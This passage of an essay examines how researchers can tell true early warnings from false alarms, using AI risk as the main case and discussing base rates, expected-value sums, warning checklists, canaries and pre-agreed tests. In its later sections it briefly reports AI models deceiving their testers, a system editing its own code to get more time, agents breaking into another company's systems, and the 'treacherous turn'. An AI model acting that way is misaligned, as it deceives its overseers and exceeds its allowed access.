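Yampolskiy gives one direct piece of evidence that fear for funding played a part. After a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers who worried about its effect on AI research and funding contacted its authors. His comparison of the AI industry to the tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, doesn't fit these four episodes well. Tobacco companies paid for long campaigns to make the science look unsettled, and as late as 2018 no AI company had done anything similar. Most of the scepticism appeared in articles and interviews, in the ordinary tone of intellectual debate.

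Yampolskiy borrows a distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, and politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. The distinction is hard for outsiders to apply because the same sentence can serve both purposes. Samuel, for example, worked for a company that sold computers and also believed what he wrote.

In the 1970s AI researchers had good reason to fear for their grants. By 2015 companies were competing to hire them, and many were as sceptical of the warnings as before, so fear for their livelihoods can't have been the main cause by then. Regulation had become the larger threat to the companies, which gave them a reason to deny the danger. Yet in 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies warned of extinction, and Ng attributed such warnings to commercial interest too. If commercial interest can explain both denying a danger and announcing it,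 it doesn't explain either very well. Safety researchers also have a financial interest, since their salaries depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

The conclusion was also unpleasant. Bengio has admitted that he avoided thinking about it for years, and Yampolskiy adds that people may not want to believe in machines that would make their own abilities look unimportant. Both motives are plausible but very hard to measure in other people. Researchers also have a motive to believe the warnings, because if AI could end the world, their work matters enormously.

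The evidence about the profession's habits is firmer. Critch and Krueger observe that computer scientists had no custom of discussing in print how their work might do harm. They quote a 2018 essay in which Hecht and colleagues compared this to doctors publishing a treatment's benefits but never its side effects. A researcher who privately worried about losing control of machines had no obvious place to write about it in a paper on a faster algorithm. Specialisation had a similar effect. Hook notes that most scientists work in a narrow area, and that even a dramatic claim often has nothing to do with it. Someone who studied computer vision in 2009 and never mentioned the danger may have had no opinion about it, but outsiders could easily take the silence for a judgment that there was nothing to fear.

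## How a community can tell an early truth from a mistaken alarm

A researcher who hears a warning has to decide how much time to give it before anyone knows whether it is true. Knowing how often warnings of that kind come true would help. If half of them do, the researcher should put other work aside and listen, but if only one in 10,000 does, almost any other use of the time is better.

Nobody knows what share of expert warnings turn out to be right, because the record is skewed toward those that did. After a disaster, investigators look for someone who predicted it, and they usually find one. Most of the warnings that came to nothing are left in old newspapers and filing cabinets. To get a proper count, someone would have to collect every warning that experts in some field issued in, say, 1975, before looking at what happened next, and then follow up all of them.

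### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The nearest thing to a count of true and false alarms comes from health and environmental regulation. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which officials had ignored early warnings that proved correct. The editors had also asked industry representatives for cases in which officials had acted on a false alarm, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, published in 2013.

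They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and ended up with 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles. They accepted a case as genuine only if a government had acted to reduce the risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not there. Their verdicts break down like this:

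| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

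The other three genuine false alarms were about food and farming. From 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, which gives rats bladder cancer in a way that most scientists now think doesn't apply to people. American regulators stopped approving food irradiation for many years, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected a blight to ruin the harvest again. The blight came back but did much less damage.

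Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with misses, and that people worry about them too much. Their figures don't show this, because the study counts only false alarms that led a government to act. It therefore excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, a very clear false alarm that many British parents acted on. That exclusion makes sense for measuring how often regulators overreact, but a measure of how often warnings are false has to include such cases.

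The standard of proof also makes it hard for a case to qualify as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner themselves point out that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer has listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for accepting risks as real too readily, when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox complained that the evidence on dioxin included an assumption about how much contaminated soil children eat.

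The share of false alarms depends heavily on how one counts the doubtful cases. If all the unsettled risks turn out to be real, and one ignores the alarms that no government acted on, 4 of 64 cases were false alarms, or 6 percent. If the unsettled alarms and those no government acted on all turn out to be false, the share is 47 of 75, or 63 percent. Both figures exclude the 13 cases in which critics saw only part of the risk or the remedy had risks of its own.

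Neither number is a base rate for warnings in general, because the list includes only warnings that somebody had called an overreaction. It leaves out warnings that everyone accepted and warnings that everyone forgot. Most of the cases also concern chemicals, foods and medicines, which scientists can test on rats, so they are a poor guide to warnings about a machine that nobody has built.

### What a small chance is worth

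Some invented numbers show what a community could do if it did have a base rate. Suppose it receives 1,000 warnings of catastrophe, of which 20, or 2 percent, are true. Competent people spend a day on each and check whether its steps follow from one another and connect with accepted knowledge. This screening passes 80 percent of the true warnings and 10 percent of the false ones. So 16 true warnings and 98 false ones pass, and the chance that a warning which has passed is true is

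16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14 percent.

Six out of seven warnings that pass are still false, so a critic is right to call any one of them probably mistaken. But the right response also depends on what acting would cost and how much loss it could avert. Suppose acting in time would avert a loss of 100 units. A study that costs 1 unit is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 percent, while a halt to the technology that costs 50 units is worthwhile only above 50 percent. At a one-in-seven chance, or about 14 percent, people should fund the study and continue with the technology.

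This slightly overstates the study's value, because the study averts nothing by itself. Suppose it reliably shows whether the danger is real, and the halt goes ahead only if it is. Each true warning then saves 100 − 50 = 50 units, so a study costing 1 unit is worthwhile only if more than 2 percent of the warnings studied are true. Before screening, exactly 2 percent are true, so studying all 1,000 warnings would cost 1,000 units and save 20 × 50 = 1,000, for no net gain. Studying only the 114 that passed screening would cost 114 units and save 16 × 50 = 800.

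Polanyi defended neglect because there are far too many strange claims to test. In this example, he would be right that the community can't test them all, but wrong to neglect the 114 that pass the screening, provided the screening takes little effort. Because of the screening, the community never looks into four of the true warnings.

The conclusions depend heavily on what share of warnings are true. If only 0.2 percent were true, a warning that passed would have a 1.6 percent chance of being true, and the study would no longer be worth its cost. If 20 percent were true, the chance would be 67 percent. A halt would then be worthwhile even without a study, although studying first would still cost less if there were time. A warning can also be partly right, because real dangers come in degrees, as the National Academies point out about substances that may cause cancer.

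Still, people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. Given the costs above, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 3 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent should both support the study but not the halt. Much of the argument about AI between 2014 and 2016 was over whether the warning was true, even though the proposal under discussion was a modest research programme.

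In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan drew a related distinction between accepting a scientific theory and pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as true, and Laudan thought they should accept whichever theory has solved the most problems so far. He thought they could also sensibly spend years pursuing a theory they don't believe, even one with a much poorer record, if it is solving new problems quickly.

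Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it answers researchers who thought that working on AI safety meant believing that machines were going to attack them. But his test of recent progress is hard for a new warning to pass, because nobody has worked on it yet. His distinction also leaves out precaution. If the possible loss is large enough, people may have to take costly precautions against a danger they still think unlikely.

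### When it is too early

Even a good study is useless if it finishes after the danger arrives. People who say it is too early to act usually argue that the danger is a long way off, but they need to show that starting later would still very probably leave enough time to prepare.

In another invented example, Anna thinks a danger is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 80 years, while Ben is sure it will arrive between 30 and 50 years from now. If a survey asked them by when the danger is 50 percent likely to have arrived, both would answer 40 years from now. Suppose preparation takes 20 years. On Ben's forecast, people can wait ten years to start and still be ready just before the danger becomes possible. On Anna's forecast, there is a 25 percent chance that the danger will arrive before they are ready even if they start today, and a 37.5 percent chance if they wait ten years.

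Even odds of advanced AI arriving by some distant date don't show that it is too early to prepare, because the danger could arrive much sooner. People who want to wait need a date before which it almost certainly won't arrive, and they need to show that waiting would still leave enough time to prepare by then. Few of the AI researchers who favoured waiting did both. McCarthy thought in 1972 that advanced AI might be five years away or five hundred, which left hardly any period he could count on as safe.

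It can also be reasonable to wait if nothing done now would help. Yudkowsky considered this case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), using an example from Russell, much like the asteroid, in which an alien spaceship is due to land in thirty years. Someone who had thought carefully about the landing and saw nothing to do yet would at least have a schedule of what to start when. Yudkowsky suggested that researchers who saw no useful work should first spend two hours trying to think of some and, if they meant to work on the problem later, publish their best inadequate plan every six months.

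It is fair to ask people who say "it's too early" to try working on the problem first, if only for two hours. The attempt may produce nothing, and a plan for the wrong kind of machine is worth little, as most technical plans from 1972 would have been. But an account of where they got stuck gives other people something to work on, which "it's too early" doesn't.

### When the stakes are the end of the world

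All these sums share a weakness with the rough calculation in the first section, because anyone can make an alarm pass by claiming a large enough loss. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, sees this as less of a weakness. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk, had developed the argument in an earlier paper with the historian Matthew Connelly, in response to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The managers of the space shuttle aimed for one disaster in 100,000 launches, but their engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper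 limit on the acceptable risk to the human species.

He concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the danger. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who gives everyday examples of standards that accept one kind of error to avoid a worse one. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a real one is far worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

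Price is right that "unlikely" is a bad reason to stop listening, and that *Nature*'s editors were in no position to rule out the danger. But taking a risk seriously can mean anything from reading a paper to shutting down an industry, and his low threshold is much better suited to deciding what to read than what to shut down. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 10 million from one in a billion for an event that has never happened, so almost any warning would meet a threshold that low.

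Polanyi's requirement of plausibility is therefore still necessary, and not only because it saves time. People cannot work out what to do from the size of a possible loss alone. In 1999 Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would destroy the world, and concluded that somebody should build a superintelligence as fast as possible. I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while later warners thought it depended on slowing down. When both courses of action might end the world, people cannot choose between them by the size of the stakes and have to examine how each disaster is supposed to happen.

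Alarm over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows the two principles working together. In 2008 opponents sued in Hawaii to stop it, fearing that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's had been hitting the Earth and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. The collider went ahead. The alarm was plausible enough to examine, examining it took little effort, and other physicists could verify the refutation. AI researchers can't give an answer of that quality about advanced AI, because it has no comparable history in nature.

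Price's first rule of thumb for new risks is to listen to the experts, as far as one can tell who they are. In 2023 he could point to Russell and many other leading researchers. Someone following the same rule in 2009 would have asked the AAAI panel, which called the worst outcomes unlikely.

### Judging the person who gives the warning

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, tried to make the screening systematic in their book *Warnings* (2017). In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says they began by noticing how often investigators of a disaster find an expert whom everybody had ignored. They studied several such cases and drew up a checklist called the "Cassandra Coefficient", after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. According to Big Think's summary, it covers the person who warns, the decision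 makers who hear the warning, the predicted event, and the critics.

Some items describe failings that are easy to recognise in the history of AI. One is "diffusion of responsibility", when nobody is in charge of the problem. Another is the tendency to doubt anything that has never happened before, which Clarke called "first occurrence syndrome" in a talk reported by MIT News. A third is the "Now is Not the Time" fallacy, which is another name for deferral. Clarke also said that the genuine warners kept giving their data to other experts and asking them to find the mistake.

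Clarke and Eddy chose their main cases because the disaster had happened. Even if 80 percent of the people who were right had proven expertise and an abrasive manner, we couldn't use those traits to recognize a true warning without knowing how many of the people who were wrong had them too, and abrasive experts with a mistaken theory are not rare.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) raises this objection from the experience of picking shares for a living. One of the book's heroes foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, but thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that some company is in trouble, and the reviewer ignores most of them because the good warnings look so much like the bad ones. The reviewer then tried the checklist on the warnings about Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud. The person giving the warning scored high, the decision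 makers moderate, and the warning itself and the critics low, so the reviewer would have given the case a somewhat low priority. The results for several other warnings were inconclusive.

The book is about checking warnings, and its chapter on AI presents Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra. According to Bayesian Investor, the chapter portrays his concerns fairly well but states that nearly every expert expects an intelligence explosion within seventy years. Fewer than half did, and the mistake may come from confusing an intelligence explosion with human-level AI. The error made his warning look much better supported than it was.

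The checklist is more useful for spotting bad excuses than for judging whether a warning is true. A committee that catches itself saying "now is not the time" can stop and ask for a reason. But people can also dismiss a false warning for bad reasons, so finding a bad excuse doesn't show that the warning is true.

### Signs to watch for

A different approach is to leave the warner alone and watch the technology. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way of choosing what to watch, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. It has three steps:

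1. Ask experts in several fields which milestones lie on the way to the event in question.
2. Have them draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those it would make easier.
3. Pick out the milestones that lead to many others, or that block the only path to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with human-level AI. In earlier interviews, twenty-five experts had described what the machine learning of the time could not do. Cremer and Whittlestone turned these limitations into milestones, used their own judgment to draw the arrows between them, and found three candidate canaries, or early warning signs. A machine might form abstract representations whose parts it can separate and recombine, have a flexible memory that it can update as it learns, or reason about things it cannot see, such as intentions.

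Using canaries as warning signs is better than asking experts for a date, because it makes experts explain their expectations. But these three canaries have no agreed threshold, so nobody could say exactly when one of the warnings had occurred. The map shows grammar and mathematical reasoning as depending on the first canary. AI systems now write fluently and prove famous theorems, so either the first warning occurred without anybody announcing it, or the map was wrong about that dependency.

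Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge most of the difficulties. The maps are uncertain, a false canary can waste attention, and listing the obstacles to powerful AI might help somebody remove them. They also assume that some time will pass between the warning sign and the event. Etzioni, the sceptic of 2016, later made the same assumption when he argued that canaries would give people ample time. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, pointed out that if the interval is short, people should start worrying well before the canaries give any warning.

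Such signs have a poor record in AI. Good expected ultraintelligence to follow a program that could beat the world chess champion, but such a program arrived without it. Yudkowsky's explanation is convincing. People don't know in advance how hard each impressive task is for a machine, so the first tasks machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. People therefore often learn more about the task than about the machine from an early success.

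### Tests that both sides accept

People can reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what each result would mean. Yudkowsky once attended a conference panel where most of the eminent researchers agreed that advanced AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would reach 80 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored between 50 and 60 percent.

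Within months a paper reported up to 70 percent. The prediction seems to have barely held for its two years, since a language model scored about 90 percent in 2019. Yudkowsky thought the silence mattered more than the answers, because someone who knows what will be impossible for decades should be able to quickly name a few things that will be impossible for the next two years.

A test can help decide between two sides only if they expect different results. Suppose a worried researcher gives a 60 percent chance that some result will appear by a certain date, and a sceptic gives 10 percent. If it appears, the evidence favours the researcher's view by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic's view by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. If both had said 50 percent, the outcome might still be valuable science, but it would not be evidence for either view.

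The test also has to bear on the disputed claim. A program that solves Winograd schemas is evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but it provides very little evidence about whether people could control it. Control is harder to test because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until it is powerful enough to defy people. Both sides may therefore expect good behavior in the laboratory, and nobody has yet found a test of control on which their predictions clearly differ.

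Finally, someone has to act when the result comes in. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed surveying researchers about what would alarm them, so that others could go back to them when it happened. Another suggested also asking how many years' notice that sign would give. Both suggestions would have improved the decision on swine flu, where officials never settled on a sign that would make them start or stop.

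### Whether a fire alarm will come

Yudkowsky expected that no sign would get people to agree it was time to act, and most of his essay explains why. He starts from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when they were coughing. Each student tried to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

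A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look silly for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, meaning no moment before advanced AI arrived when all informed people agreed that it was close and that it was time to act.

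Yudkowsky argues mainly that the future of a technology looks much the same from two years away as from fifty. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Fermi was 90 percent sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he had one running three years later. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers at the frontier also judge the distance by how hard their work feels, and it always feels hard because they move on to another task once one becomes easy. Yudkowsky estimated that a student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything that the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012.

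A reader of the essay used a twenty-sided die as an illustration. If you roll it until it shows a 1, you should always expect to need another 20 rolls, even just before the last one. That expectation isn't a mistake, because there is no sign that the 1 is coming. If breakthroughs in AI arrive like that, waiting for a sign is hopeless. But if progress comes largely from more computing power and better training, it builds up gradually and people can track it. A good deal of the progress in AI since 2017 has been of this gradual kind.

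People retell the Wright and Fermi forecasts because they were so wrong, so these examples have the same weakness as Clarke and Eddy's disasters. Plenty of engineers must have said "fifty years" about something that did take fifty years or never came. Another reader objected that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. A community could likewise choose a sign, even a fairly arbitrary one, and rehearse what to do when it appears.

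Yudkowsky doubted this would work. He argued that an institution that ignores a danger thirty years away is making so many mistakes at once that one more sign won't make it competent. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. Nuclear physicists overlooked fission for four years, then changed their minds within a month once they had a clear experiment and a mechanism.

Events since then have partly contradicted him. ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statement did much of what he thought no event would do, because hundreds of prominent people publicly said they were worried and kept their reputations. He was right that agreement would not follow. LeCun saw the same evidence and was not alarmed, and governments have been slow to act. But it is very safe to predict that people will never all agree, and they often act on far less agreement than that.

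### The Lemoine effect

In *The Lemoine Effect*, a 2025 page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, added a reason to expect warnings to get weaker with repetition. The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and met with ridicule. Yudkowsky and Soares think he was probably wrong about LaMDA. They argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, when it is still too early, and others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology justifies the alarm, everyone has learned to see the worry as foolish.

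They list events that people once expected to count as warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and a system from the company Sakana tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. Each was minor, and each made the next one less newsworthy. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the same site, they add that even an obvious AI disaster would probably involve a clumsy system and so wouldn't teach people much about superintelligence.

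A mistaken alarm can plausibly make people less willing to hear other warnings. Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment may well have done this to his argument about goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it happens to all alarms about AI, and the largest alarm, that machines might escape human control, is a counterexample. People raised it for about seventy years, usually too early, and critics mocked them for it. Hinton and Bengio still took up the warning in 2023, because the machines had improved. Anthropic has even reopened Lemoine's question by starting a research programme on whether its models have welfare that matters. And when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work.

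If the effect is even partly real, warners who speak early enough to leave time for preparation use up their credibility by doing so. They can reduce this problem by saying that the current machine is harmless but one with a specified capability would not be. Critics could attach conditions to their dismissals too. "No, because it can't plan more than a few steps ahead" is a good reply until a machine can plan further, whereas "No, that's science fiction" gives no condition for reconsidering, however much the machines improve.

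### Bostrom's warning as it stood in 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a reasonable test case for these tools, although anyone applying them in 2026 knows what came next, and hindsight will make the right signs seem easier to spot than they were at the time.

A careful reader screening the early warnings could have passed the argument about the off switch, which was close to accepted theory, but marked as a guess the argument that one machine would quickly get ahead of all the others.

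That reader could take the odds from Bostrom's own poll, in which the most-cited researchers' average was 8 percent, or a little over 2 percent on the most sceptical reading. With the invented costs used earlier, either figure is high enough to justify a study but far too low to justify a halt, which Bostrom was not proposing.

The actual cost of the research strengthens the case for it. The first round of grants in 2015 came to about $7 million, when about 7 billion people were alive. A sceptic might have given the catastrophe one chance in 1,000 and expected the research to remove only a thousandth of that risk. The grants would still have saved an expected 7,000 lives, at $1,000 each. The sceptic could avoid this conclusion only by holding that the research would achieve nothing or make things worse. That was a possible view, but Russell had by then described specific work, and anyone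 who held it needed to say what was wrong with that work.

The same researchers gave a 50% chance that a machine able to do most jobs would exist by 2050. Like Anna's and Ben's 40 years, that is a median estimate, so it doesn't show that anyone could safely wait. The centuries that Ng and Brooks expected would have shown that waiting was safe, if either man had had good grounds for expecting them.

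Someone applying Clarke and Eddy's checklist to Bostrom's warning could have reached whichever answer they preferred. It counts in his favour that critics told him now was not the time and that nobody was responsible for the problem, but his lack of data counts against him.

The most useful tool would have been a test agreed in advance, and the sceptics had nearly stated one in their own arguments. Ng argued that the danger was remote because programs translated worse than people despite far more practice. Brooks argued the same because a program could label a picture of a baby without knowing anything about babies. Ng could have added that he would reconsider once a program translated as well as a professional, and Brooks that he would do so once a program could answer ordinary questions about what was in a picture and what might happen next. Passing either test would not have shown that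 AI was dangerous, but it would have removed a stated reason for not looking into the question, and there would have been no dispute later about when that happened.
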